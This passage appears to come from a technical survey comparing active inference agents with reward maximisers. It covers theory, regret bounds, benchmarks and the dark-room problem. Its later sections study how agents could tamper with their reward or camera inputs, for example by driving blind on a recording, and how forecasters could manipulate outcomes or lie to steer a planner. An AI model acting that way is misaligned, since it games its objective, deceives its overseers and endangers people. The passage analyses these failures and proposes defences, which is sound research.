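Neither theorem determines τ. Dividing the reward by τ changes the preference distribution, while the entropy corrections change the objective, and a designer can choose each independently. An owner who wants the robot to ring fewer doorbells still has to choose τ, which sets how much reward a nat of information is worth.

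## When do active inference agents and reward maximisers act differently?

As τ approaches zero, information counts for less, and an active inference agent can behave exactly like a reward maximiser. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that in this limit the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy, G, also has the highest expected reward. The proof covers tasks with a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the agent knows the rewards and how its actions change the world, that it computes its beliefs exactly, and that its preferences come from the reward through p ∝ exp(u/τ). If several sequences earn the same reward, the agent prefers one that keeps many future states possible and makes its observations informative.

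The best fixed sequence of actions can still be a poor plan. Suppose the delivery robot can take the ring road for a certain reward of 6, or drive to a roundabout, where a traffic officer sends it to the north or south side with equal probability. It earns 10 if it then turns left on the north side or right on the south side, and nothing if it turns the wrong way. The robot will see which side it is on before it turns, so it can always earn 10 by going to the roundabout. But the fixed sequences "roundabout, then left" and "roundabout, then right" each earn only 5 on average, so a robot that compares fixed sequences would choose the ring road.

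Da Costa and colleagues prove that standard active inference, which scores fixed sequences like these, can match the best reward maximiser when it plans one step ahead, but not further. A recursive version, sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last decision. It finds the best turn on each side of the roundabout, then values the roundabout assuming it will make those turns. As τ approaches zero, this becomes backward induction, which maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Practical versions only approximate the agent's beliefs, so their reward depends on how good the approximation is.

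When τ is above zero, the agents can differ even if there is nothing left to learn. If the robot always sees its own state, minimising G is equivalent to maximising

E[u] + τ × (entropy of future states)

Suppose one road always leads to the same depot and earns the robot 10 units, while another leads to one of four depots at random and earns it 9.5. The random road adds 1.39 nats of entropy, so the robot prefers it whenever τ is above 0.5/1.39 = 0.36.

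The robot in front of the random screen in the previous section had no such preference because its model treated the pictures as random observations of a single state, the screen. If the model counted each picture as a separate state, the robot would get a bonus of 1.39 nats every time it looked at the screen. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) proves that this attraction to random outcomes can make an agent lose reward in every episode, even if the designer gives it the true rules and rewards of its world.

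### Control as inference

Control as inference also plans by calculating probabilities, but it has no information term. The designer adds an imaginary observation, "this step went well", with a probability proportional to exp(r/τ). The agent then infers which actions it would have taken if every step had gone well. Provided the designer stops it from also inferring that it will be lucky, the resulting policy maximises

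E[Σ(r + τH(π))]

where H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choice at each step. Up to a constant, this is the KL-penalised objective from the section on flawed rewards, with a reference policy that picks every action equally often.

At τ = 1, the active inference robot that could ring a customer's bell or try a neighbour rang the bell 57% of the time. A control-as-inference robot would ring it 40% of the time, because trying the neighbour brings slightly more reward. It would ring just as often if the bell revealed nothing, since it explores only by acting partly at random.

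### When a reward maximiser looks for information

A reward maximiser will seek information without a bonus for doing so if the information will earn it more reward later. Suppose a robot has to leave a parcel in a locker at either the front or the back entrance, and the customer is equally likely to want either one. The right locker earns 10 units of reward and the wrong one earns nothing, and the robot never finds out whether it chose correctly. It can phone the customer first to ask, which subtracts 2 units. It averages 5 units without the call and gets 8 with it, so it phones. Before that subtraction, the answer raises its average reward by 5 units, so it would phone whenever calling subtracted less than 5. If both lockers earned 10 units, the answer would not increase its reward, and it would not phone if calling subtracted anything.

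This robot is Bayes-optimal, meaning that its plans take into account how its beliefs will change. A standard active inference robot gives the answer a bonus of 0.69τ in both cases, because the answer always settles a fifty-fifty question. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) explains why the bonus can still help. The standard robot plans as if it will never update its beliefs, so it expects only 5 units from the delivery even if it phones first. The bonus stands in for the benefit of learning the answer, which the plan leaves out. If phoning means giving up 2 units, the robot phones when τ is above 2.9. But at τ = 3 it would also phone when both lockers earn the same.

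Wei compares three agents that know the rules of the world and update their beliefs as they act. One is Bayes-optimal, one ignores future observations when it plans, and one ignores them but receives the information bonus. Wei proves an upper limit on how much reward an agent loses by ignoring future observations, and a tighter limit for the agent with the bonus. The information part of the first limit is proportional to γR·I/(1 − γ)², where I is the average information gain per step and R is the largest possible reward. The bonus subtracts I/(1 − γ) times the same constant of proportionality.

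With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, these quantities are 9,900I and 100I, so the bonus reduces that part of the limit by only about 1%. Wei describes the limits as conservative, and a tighter upper limit does not prove that an agent earns more. The theorem also assumes that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, almost three times as much as the phone call, and that the reward made possible by a new observation outweighs the loss of further information bonuses.

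A sophisticated inference agent values the answer even without the bonus, because its planning already counts the 5 units that the answer will earn. The bonus is added to this, so the agent would give up as much as 5 + 0.69τ units for the call. At τ = 3, that is 7.1 units for an answer worth 5. So the better an active inference agent plans, the less it needs its bonus. This may also explain why only the agent with full credit for information checked the rocks in RockSample. The RockSample agents held their beliefs fixed while planning, so the credit had to stand in for the value of finding out.

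Being more certain can only help an ordinary reward maximiser on average, because it can choose its actions better. An active inference agent also receives an information bonus, which is larger when the agent is unsure because there is more to find out. Wei warns that this may distract it from its task. One alternative, from research on active sensing, rewards the agent for being certain rather than for becoming more certain. Wei suggests that this may be less distracting when there is also a task to do.

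### The one term that is not an ordinary reward

Under a fixed world model, an error penalty can often be folded into the reward, because both are linear in state-action occupancy. Milosevic and colleagues show that this almost works for active inference too. Their agent reacts to the state it is in instead of following a fixed sequence. If d(s,a) is its occupancy at a given step, its expected free energy is, up to a constant,

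G = Σ d(s,a)·c(s,a) − Σ H(next state)

where both sums also run over the steps of the episode. The cost c is the expected surprisal, under the agent's preferences, of whatever the action leads to. It is fixed, so on its own it would be an ordinary reward with the sign reversed. The entropy of the states is the only part that isn't linear in d.

An active inference robot with τ = 1 that chose between the square, with a reward of 1, and the yard, with a reward of 0, would do best by going to the square on 73% of days, like the earlier robot with an entropy bonus. G is convex in d, so any policy that small changes cannot improve is the best one overall, and the robot can't get stuck in the yard. No fixed reward would make 73% the only best frequency, because a reward maximiser would either always go to the place with the higher reward or, if the rewards were equal, do equally well with any mixture.

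#### Solving it with a reward that keeps changing

Milosevic and colleagues find the best policy by solving a series of ordinary reward problems. They calculate how often the current policy reaches each state, and then give each state a reward of

ln p(state) − ln(current probability of reaching it)

plus terms that do not affect the example here. The first part comes from the preferences, and the second is a bonus for places that the policy rarely visits. A backward pass then works out the long-term value Q of each action, and the algorithm multiplies the old probability of each action by exp(ηQ), where η is a step size. This kind of update is called soft reinforcement learning, because it shifts the policy gradually towards better actions instead of switching to the best one.

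The robot starts by splitting its days evenly between the square and the yard, with η = 0.5. The novelty bonus is 0.69 for both places, so the square leads by its full unit of reward, and the robot's share of days there rises to 62%. This makes the square less novel than the yard and shrinks its lead to half a unit. The share then rises to 68%, then 71%, and settles at 73%, where the yard's greater novelty exactly cancels the square's reward.

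The gap between the algorithm's best G so far and the true minimum provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of updates. The guaranteed step size for an episode of T steps is 2/(T(T + 1)), which is 0.013 for 12 steps. The experiments used 0.05, and the paper describes the guarantee as loose.

#### What the gridworlds test

The first experiment used a grid of 25 squares, with the agent in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Preferences fell gradually with distance from the goal. A reward-only version of the algorithm, without the entropy term, went straight to the goal, while the active inference agent stayed spread out over the grid. The active inference agent reached a lower G than the reward-only agent, as expected, because the reward-only agent wasn't minimising G. It also reached a lower G than ordinary gradient descent on G, which is a fairer comparison.

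The agent's preferences help explain the spread. Each step away from the goal divided a square's preferred probability by e^0.5, which left the goal square itself with only 18%. An agent that stayed at the goal would therefore not match the preferred distribution.

In the second experiment, the agent had to learn how its moves worked on a slippery grid of 100 squares, and it could confuse one square with the neighbouring squares. After 2,500 steps, Milosevic and colleagues measured the average error in the agent's predicted move probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.

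| Agent | Error (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Soft reinforcement learning on G | 0.126 |
| Gradient descent on G | 0.248 |
| Active inference looking 5 steps ahead | 0.252 |
| Active inference looking 3 steps ahead | 0.345 |
| Reward only | 0.691 |

The last row is weak evidence about reward maximisers in general. Every square in this test was equally preferred, so the reward-only agent had nothing to pursue and kept choosing its moves at random. A reward maximiser with a goal on the far side of the grid would have had a reason to learn the way there.

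The other rows compare methods of minimising the same objective, but the methods did not all plan equally far ahead. The soft reinforcement learner planned over all 25 steps of an episode. G did not directly credit the agents for learning the rules of movement. The soft reinforcement learner seems to have learned them faster because the entropy term made it visit more places.

### How much curiosity is enough?

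In the experiments so far, the designer chose the weight on information. Two papers from 2026 examine what weight an agent needs to learn its task without losing too much reward on the way. Both measure the loss as regret, the total reward an agent misses compared with one that acts optimally from the start. If a robot loses 2 units of reward every day, its regret grows in proportion to time. If its regret after K days is instead 2√K, its average daily loss falls towards zero as K grows.

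Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, study an agent that repeatedly chooses the action with the highest value of

τ·I − E[h]

where I is the information the action should bring, and h, which is never negative, is the agent's estimate of how much it will lose. They call the weight the curiosity coefficient. It does the same job as τ and may change from round to round. Their main condition, sufficient curiosity, is that at least one available action has τ·I ≥ E[h], so that its information covers its expected loss.

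The chosen action must then satisfy the inequality too, since no other action scores higher. If the agent is deciding among a set of hypotheses, the total information it gains cannot exceed its initial uncertainty. With ten equally likely hypotheses, this uncertainty is 2.3 nats, so at τ = 2 the agent's total expected loss cannot exceed 4.6 units.

By the same argument, the agent learns which hypothesis is true, provided that the actions it chooses have outcomes that distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose the wrong hypotheses predict losses at least A higher on average than the true one does. The agent then needs at most τH₀/(Aε) rounds to bring the expected probability of the wrong hypotheses down to ε, where H₀ is its initial uncertainty. With A = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the agent with ten hypotheses needs at most 185 rounds.

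When an agent searches for the best point on an unknown smooth function, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on its regret with three parts. The first is the largest τ used times ρ, where ρ is the most information the agent could collect in T rounds. The second grows like √(Tρ). The third is the sum of the errors in h as an estimate of the true loss. If τ stays bounded, ρ grows slowly, and h becomes accurate, average regret falls to zero.

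The condition on curiosity gets harder to meet as the agent learns, because less information is left to gain. If the best remaining action brings 0.001 nats of information and the agent still expects to lose 0.1 units, τ has to be 100. The limit on regret contains the largest τ, so it may then guarantee very little.

Their experiments show that too little or too much curiosity can increase regret. In a simple search task with curiosity weights from 0.3 to 6, the smallest weight led to the least regret because it was already sufficient. In a simulated power grid with 40 settings to choose, regret didn't level off when the weight was too small, and it grew larger before levelling off when the weight was higher than necessary. In a search for the source of a chemical plume, and in two related tasks, the agent needed a higher weight when its sensors provided less information. The graphs show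 averages with error bars of only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the runs varied more than the graphs suggest.

#### Why a fixed weight fails

Kandemir and Çelikok consider agents that act over several steps and must learn the rules of their world. They compare active inference with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning method that adds a margin for error to its estimate of each action's value. Both agents hold the same beliefs, so their greedy versions differ only in how they decide what to explore.

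The problem is that the information gained from each trip shrinks faster than the error in the robot's estimate. After n trips along a new route, the robot's estimate of how often it arrives on time is typically off by up to 0.5/√n, while one more trip provides about 1/(2n) nats of information.

| Trips | Typical error | Information from one more trip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.05 nats |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.005 nats |
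| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 nats |

Suppose the robot earns 1 unit for each punctual parcel. It knows that its old route is on time for half of its parcels, and it has made ten training trips on a new route that is really on time for 60%. About one robot in 18 will see at most three punctual trips out of ten. At τ = 1, the new route then scores at most 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, against 0.5 for the old one. The robot never takes the new route again, so it never discovers its mistake, and it earns an average of 0.1 units less on each later trip.

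Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this can happen for any fixed weight τ. For each weight, they construct a task with four states and two actions in which, with probability at least 1/24, the agent almost stops taking the best action. To keep regret on the order of √K over K episodes, τ generally has to grow at least as fast as √K, so four times as many episodes require at least twice the weight.

The paper also proves that ordinary active inference and control as inference have steadily growing regret, but for a simpler reason. These agents choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on a fixed τ, so they never stop choosing bad ones. This is less damaging to the theory than the unlucky robot example, because a designer could make the choices less random over time.

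They fix this by using the square root of the information gain, multiplied by the range of possible values and a factor that grows slowly with experience. Even without that last factor, the bonus for the unlucky robot would be 2√0.05 = 0.45. The new route would score 0.75, and the robot would try it again. This calibrated agent has regret of order √K, but its guarantee is still weaker than that of Bayes-UCBVI by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to. In their analysis, then, even the corrected form of information seeking brings no advantage for a single fixed reward.

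#### Do the two results conflict?

| | Li and colleagues | Kandemir and Çelikok |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One choice per round | Several steps per episode, with a finite set of states |
| What the agent must learn | Which hypothesis is true, or an unknown smooth function | How actions change the state |
| Weight on information | Above a threshold that can change every round | Fixed |
| Regret | Average falls to zero if the weight stays bounded and the loss estimates become accurate | Steady loss on some tasks |

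The theorems are compatible, because the unlucky robot breaks Li and colleagues' assumptions. If h counts every late parcel as a loss, the new route has an expected loss of at least 0.7 and yields 0.05 nats of information, so τ would have to be at least 14. At that weight the robot would go back to the new route. If h instead measures the shortfall from the route the robot believes is best, the old route meets the condition trivially, because its expected loss and information gain are both zero. But h is then wrong by 0.1 on every trip, and those errors add up in the bound on regret.

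The practical advice is harder to reconcile. For optimisation, Li and colleagues recommend starting with a high weight and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. In Kandemir and Çelikok's calibrated agent, the number of reward units per nat rises roughly as the square root of the number of visits. Li and colleagues' condition can also require the weight to rise, and elsewhere they suggest raising it when the expected information gain is small. A designer who lowers τ on a schedule risks creating the unlucky robot.

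#### When the goal keeps changing

Information seeking does better when someone keeps changing the goal after studying what the agent has learned. For example, an owner might read the robot's logs every night, find the streets it has misjudged, and build the next day's rewards around them. Bayes-UCBVI's margin for error protects it against mistakes about any one goal fixed in advance, but not against a goal chosen to exploit its mistakes. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that it can then lose nearly as much as an agent that never learns. Their calibrated agent, which has a different starting belief, keeps a large enough margin for every possible goal at once.

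This protection comes with more regret in the hardest cases. There, an agent that doesn't treat past goals as evidence about the world has about √S times as much regret as it would with a fixed goal, where S is the number of states. The best possible agent has about S^¼ times as much. With 10,000 states, these factors are 100 and 10. Active inference has the larger factor because it treats goals as preferences to act on, not as evidence. An older kind of reinforcement learner, which keeps a margin around all its estimated probabilities, offers similar protection, so active inference has an advantage only over methods that tailor the margin to one goal.

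Curiosity can also mislead an agent that is learning how to group its observations into states. Kandemir and Çelikok describe an active inference agent that is curious about which observations each state produces. It can prefer a worse action because that action keeps producing observations it has never seen. The delivery robot, for example, might visit a market every day because new posters keep appearing on the stalls. If the world has more than about twice as many observations as the agent has episodes, the agent may never run out of new ones.

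### Benchmark comparisons

Da Costa and colleagues cite several studies in which active inference agents earned about as much reward as reinforcement learners, or more, though not in every case. The advantage was clearest in environments whose rules changed. A comparison has to keep everything else the same to show whether the objective caused the advantage.

*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test on standard control tasks. The agent learned a model of the world, used it to plan at every step, and minimised the free energy of the expected future, the alternative to G from the previous section. It could see the state of the world directly, so it explored only to learn how that state changes.

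| Task | When the agent is rewarded | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | At the goal only | Reward only; reward plus a bonus for uncertain predictions | Solved in the first episode, while the others on average failed to explore well enough |
| Cup Catch | At the goal only | The same two | All similar, after about 20 episodes |
| Half Cheetah, running and flipping | Throughout | Soft actor-critic after 100 episodes | Substantially more reward |
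| Ant Maze | Never | Random actions | Covered more of the maze in 35 episodes |

Mountain Car gives the best evidence that the information term affects behaviour. The car is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must first roll back to build up speed, so an agent without a reason to explore may never reach the top. When the information term was removed from the objective, leaving only reward, the agent stayed in the region that random actions can reach. In Cup Catch, random actions were enough to find the goal, and the information term made no visible difference. Each result is an average of five runs.

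The Half Cheetah result is harder to interpret because the comparison had no reward-only version of the planner. The baseline, soft actor-critic, doesn't learn a model or plan, so it usually needs far more experience. It also does much less computation before each move. The improvement could therefore have come entirely from learning a model, especially as Tschantz and colleagues chose this task as one that does not require directed exploration. In Ant Maze, random movement is a very weak baseline, and the agent that seeks uncertain predictions would have been a more informative one.

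Active inference generally takes a lot of computation, because the standard method scores every possible sequence of moves. With four possible moves, there are 64 sequences of three moves but more than a million of ten. Da Costa and colleagues list three remedies: planning at several levels of detail, searching only the promising sequences, and training a neural network to plan. Reinforcement learners that plan with a model have the same problem and use similar remedies, so an active inference agent with a better search method can beat a reward maximiser for reasons unrelated to curiosity.

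Milosevic and colleagues report that expected free energy is still hard to scale up. They also cite a 2024 study by Théophile Champion and colleagues as evidence that agents using deep neural networks to minimise expected free energy can end up choosing the same action every time.

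## Would the agent make its world predictable instead of earning reward?

When λ is above 3, the delivery robot stops working and stays in the closed room at the depot. Philosophers and neuroscientists debate a similar case, the dark-room problem, in which an agent's only aim is to minimise surprise. Such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because almost nothing unexpected would happen. People and animals don't live like this, so critics conclude that minimising surprise can't be their only aim.

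The critics are attacking theories of the mind, mainly the free energy principle and predictive processing theories, which hold that the brain's central task is to reduce prediction error. For machines the worry is practical, because a surprise-minimising agent did stand still in a static maze.

### The dark room

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue, following the philosopher Colin Klein, that hunger would not make an agent leave a dark room if it minimised only prediction error. Hunger there is easy to predict, since it grows steadily until the agent dies, so the agent would have no reason to eat.

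Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, discuss a better reply in a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, argues that the objection confuses entropy with surprise. The signals in a dark room hardly vary, so their entropy is close to zero, but their surprise depends on the model that predicts them. If a creature's model always gives darkness a probability of 0.01, every look at the room has a surprise of 4.61 nats, however constant the darkness is. That creature will leave, while an animal that evolved to live in caves will stay.

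*Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) applies the idea to food. An animal may predict adequate blood sugar even during a famine. This prediction is too deeply ingrained for hunger to change it much, so the animal has to reduce the error by looking for food. The paper calls such predictions optimistic.

This explains why the creature leaves the room, but it also lets a theorist explain almost any behaviour by choosing a suitable model. In the 2012 conversation, Thornton imagines several camera robots at a football stadium, all minimising surprise while looking at the same pink blob. One models images as blobs, so it does nothing. Another models them as fine textures, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. A robot that understands football recognises the blob as an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer will select the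 model with the lowest free energy for the environment. Clark objects that somebody must first decide what job the robots have and how long the test lasts.

Sun and Firestone think the reply only moves the goal into the predictions. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, perhaps they dance because they predict that they won't stay still. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner claimed that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or empty, and Sun and Firestone raise the same objection to self-prediction.

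*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* develops the point by adding a drip and a thermostat to the room so that every bodily prediction comes true, and suggests that people would probably still leave. It also argues that we can't tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what a person wants, since an ascetic may not look forward to a feast. Pessimistic predictions are another difficulty. Somebody who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to keep watch, but a mechanism that makes predictions come true should lead to more drinking.

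Both sides seem to be right, but about different questions. A fixed prediction of food can make an agent look for food because, like a preference distribution in active inference, it is a reward in another form. So a surprise minimiser can behave sensibly, but only if it has goals. That is a serious concession for a theory meant to explain the whole mind by one principle, but it matters much less to an engineer, who knows which predictions she fixed.

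Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, give another reason for the agent to leave the room. Leaving increases prediction error at first but helps the agent predict better later, and minimising expected free energy favours actions that the agent learns from. Sun and Firestone object that Seth and colleagues don't specify how far ahead the agent looks. They also point out that terminally ill people sometimes take an exciting last trip, which is unlikely to improve their predictions for long. Seth and colleagues write that the preference for learning arises naturally from the mathematics, but three of the four researchers had argued the same year, in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, that it does not follow from extending free energy into the future.

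### What a reward term changes

Friston's reply is that a creature leaves the dark room because it never comes to expect darkness. This doesn't apply to the blended agent, which predicts with a learned model and so comes to expect darkness after spending time in the room.

Suppose a robot's model, like SMiRL's, tracks only where the robot spends its days. The robot has worked for 98 days and never stayed in the closed room. If the model starts with one imaginary day at work and one in the room, so that neither has zero probability, the probability of a day in the room is now 1 in 100. The first day there has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. After ten days in the room, the next has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, and after 98 days, 0.69. Minimising surprisal would at first keep this robot at work, but if a breakdown kept it in the room for a year, going back to work would be more surprising than staying.

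If the model instead predicts each observation from the previous one, observations in the room soon have almost no surprisal, however rarely the robot goes there. The designer could restore Friston's reply by freezing the model, but this would amount to adding a second reward.

The argument from long-run learning partly holds. A pure surprise minimiser can't improve on the room by learning outside it, because the room offers zero error forever. With a reward term, learning can be worthwhile. After the month of practice that halves the market's surprise, the market would be better than the room for any λ below 3.33. But the robot will spend the month practising only if its planning takes future learning into account, since J has no separate term for information.

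The reward itself is a simpler answer. Schwarz, a philosopher, argues that the dark-room problem arises if there is no independent source of goals. In J, the designer supplies one through the reward. A battery that runs down in the closed room is as predictable as hunger, so the error term doesn't penalise it, but the owner can subtract reward for a flat battery. The robot then leaves whenever another option scores higher than staying in the room, where each score is the reward minus λ times the surprise.

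Pure reward maximisers can get stuck too. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) describes a "dark room" as any highly rewarding state that an agent tries to stay in. A robot rewarded for washing dirty clothes might soil clean ones so that it can keep washing. Setting λ to zero removes the preference for predictable states, but the designer still has to get the reward right.

### Faking the inputs

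A robot that can't find a quiet room could make its observations predictable by covering its camera. Ring and Orseau study this possibility in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which the agent can program to change everything it observes. Their agents are idealised because they consider every computable environment that fits their experience, which no real machine could do.

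A reward-seeking agent can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box brings at least P on average. Not using it brings at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box by the time

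P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work, it needs to be 67% sure that the box is real. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure.

A prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by probability, so the agent makes about log₂(1/p) mistakes before it settles on a hypothesis that started with probability p. "There is a box" starts with a higher probability than a full description of the real world because it is true in many possible worlds. If the two probabilities were 1 in 16 and 1 in a million, the agent would discover the box after about 4 mistakes but would need about 20 to learn the full description. Once the agent thinks the box is probably real, it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable.

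A knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It learns nothing about the world behind the box by watching the output of its own program, so it would stop learning if it used the box all the time. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an optimal version, which already knows the true environment when it chooses its actions, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude only that the optimal agent will not use the box consistently, so it might still do so occasionally. They offer most of these claims as arguments rather than proofs.

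The reward seeker has to change only one number to fake its reward, but the prediction seeker has to replace what it sees, and so loses some information about the world. This difference matters when the agent is in danger, because the reward seeker can still watch for threats. In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reward seeker then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive.

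#### Tampering by a blended agent

Ring and Orseau do not consider an agent with both a reward and an error penalty, so the following is an extension of their argument and not one of their results. Say the robot's best honest policy earns r with error e, and tampering would give it r′ with error e′. Tampering scores higher if

λ(e − e′) > r − r′

If the robot controls both its reward signal and its other inputs, it can set r′ to the maximum and e′ to zero. Tampering then scores higher than honest work for any positive weight λ, unless honest work already brings the maximum reward with no surprise.

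If the owner counts the parcels by hand, the robot can't fake its reward, but it can still play an old recording through its own camera. It would then drive through the market from memory and deliver fewer parcels, earning 4 units instead of 10, but nothing in the recording would surprise it.

| Option | Reward, surprise | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy market | 10, 6 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −14 |
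| Routine job | 6, 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Closed room | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market with the recording | 4, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the market, tampering loses 6 units of reward and avoids 6 nats of prediction error, so the robot starts to tamper when λ passes 1. It then never takes the hospital job or retreats to the closed room, because driving blind scores higher than both. Raising λ above 1 to make the robot more cautious would therefore make it drive blind through a crowded market.

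If the robot could silence sensors individually, it would silence each one whose surprise, multiplied by λ, exceeded the reward gained from its information. This can be harmless. At λ = 1, the robot would lose little by silencing a microphone that picks up 2 nats of street noise and adds 0.1 units of reward. But it could also silence a microphone that would have picked up a pedestrian's shout, because the shout may be surprising and bring in no reward.

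One defence is to calculate the prediction error from a copy of the raw camera feed that the robot can't alter. Playing the recording would then reduce the robot's reward without reducing its penalty. The robot could still make the world itself more predictable, for instance by staying in the closed room.

Replacing the penalty with a bonus for information gain would give the robot a reason to keep its camera accurate, but would not stop it from tampering with the reward signal. A robot that could change only the reward reading would set it to the maximum and keep exploring.

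### Forecasts that change events

An agent can also make its forecasts come true without touching its sensors if people act on those forecasts. The forum post *Predictors as Agents* describes a hypothetical system that watches an AI laboratory through a camera and learns only to predict what the camera will show. The laboratory's researchers read its predictions and plan around them. To be accurate, a prediction must be a fixed point, meaning that it is still right after people have reacted to it.

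There may be several fixed points. If the system predicts that Alice will denounce her colleague Bob, he may spread rumours about her and provoke her into doing so. If it predicts that she will support him, he may make peace with her and win her support. The post argued that a powerful predictor would choose whichever future was easier to predict. If a system combined such a predictor with a policy, the predictor might steer the system towards predictable results even when they served the policy's objective less well.

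The author later added a note retracting this argument. If the predictor gives future A a probability of 70% and future B a probability of 30%, and each comes about when the system predicts it, the data it trains on will be 70% A and 30% B, which its predictions already match. If it predicts the details of A badly, training improves those predictions but does not move probability to B just because B is easier to predict. The author now expects the proportions to stay the same or drift, probably towards A. Fixed points that are simpler to learn may still get more weight, but the predictor does not search for the future with the best score.

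The retraction applies to systems that learn only by fitting data, as Dreamer's world model does. It doesn't cover a blended agent's policy, which is directly rewarded through λ for reducing error. For example, suppose the robot chooses what to text its customers. If half of them are usually at home, the robot averages 0.69 nats of surprise each time it rings a doorbell. If the text "you will probably be out" persuades 95% of all customers not to wait, the average falls to 0.20 nats. At λ = 2, that reduction is worth about 1 unit of reward per customer.

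*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2025, AAAI) lists several ways a predictor might come to influence events even without an explicit penalty. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or competition between companies might favour models whose forecasts come true. A model trained on historical data might also keep its learned behaviour in a setting where its forecasts affect events.

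#### Why scores favour extreme outcomes

A scoring rule is proper if an honest forecast gets the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Negative surprisal, also called the log score, is strictly proper. But an honest forecast of 50% has an expected surprisal of 0.69 nats, while an honest forecast of 10% or 90% has only 0.33. This difference matters only if the forecaster can affect the event, because it can then get a better expected score by making the event nearly certain or nearly impossible.

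Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the AI announces a probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are the fixed points, 10%, 60% and 90%. The table compares them with two dishonest forecasts, using the log score.

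| Announced chance of a run | Real chance | Expected surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 8.6% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.25 |

The best possible forecast is about 97%, which exaggerates the danger and almost guarantees the run. Honest forecasts of a 10% and a 90% chance of a run have the same expected log score.

Exaggeration improves the score because a proper score is flat near the honest forecast. A small exaggeration barely worsens the score through lost accuracy, but the change it causes in the event improves the score in direct proportion. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. They can design scoring rules that bring the best forecast as close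 to honesty as they like when an event has two outcomes and the forecaster has limited influence, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Using a model that includes audits, Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that deters it.

Repeated retraining is safer than choosing the best-scoring forecast. If the newspaper's AI replaces its forecast with the rate of bank runs that followed the last one, it settles at 10% if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. Both forecasts match the rate of runs that follows them, and the starting point determines which one the AI reaches. *Predictors as Agents* arrives at a similar view. The starting point would still matter a great deal to depositors.

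#### When no honest forecast exists

Hudson also describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the extra care lowers that risk from 90% to 20%. No forecast can be right for these patients, because any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that does not trigger the extra care, and it leaves the patients with a 90% risk of death.

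A forecaster can avoid the contradiction by giving a separate forecast for each action, here 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct forecast always exists when forecasts are conditional on something that screens off their influence on the outcome. It also proves that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to make the correct forecast the best one.

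Hudson illustrates the remaining problem with an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. In the delivery robot's terms, a planner wants parcels to arrive on time and asks a forecaster about two routes. The first delivers 50% of parcels on time and the second 25%. If the forecaster is honest, the planner picks the first route and the expected surprisal is 0.69 nats. If the forecaster claims that the first route delivers only 20% on time, the planner picks the second, where an honest forecast has an expected surprisal of 0.56 nats. The lie goes undetected because no parcels take the first route.

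#### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and give each its own score minus the others' average. The planner uses the more favourable forecast for each route. If one forecaster claims 20% for the first route and the other honestly reports 50%, the planner still takes the first route. The liar's expected surprisal there is 0.92 nats and the honest forecaster's is 0.69, so their expected final scores are −0.22 and +0.22 respectively.

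If both forecasters told the same lie, the planner would take the second route and both would score zero. Either could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth, so the shared lie is not stable. Steering the planner towards a more predictable route gives neither forecaster an advantage, because it improves both raw scores equally.

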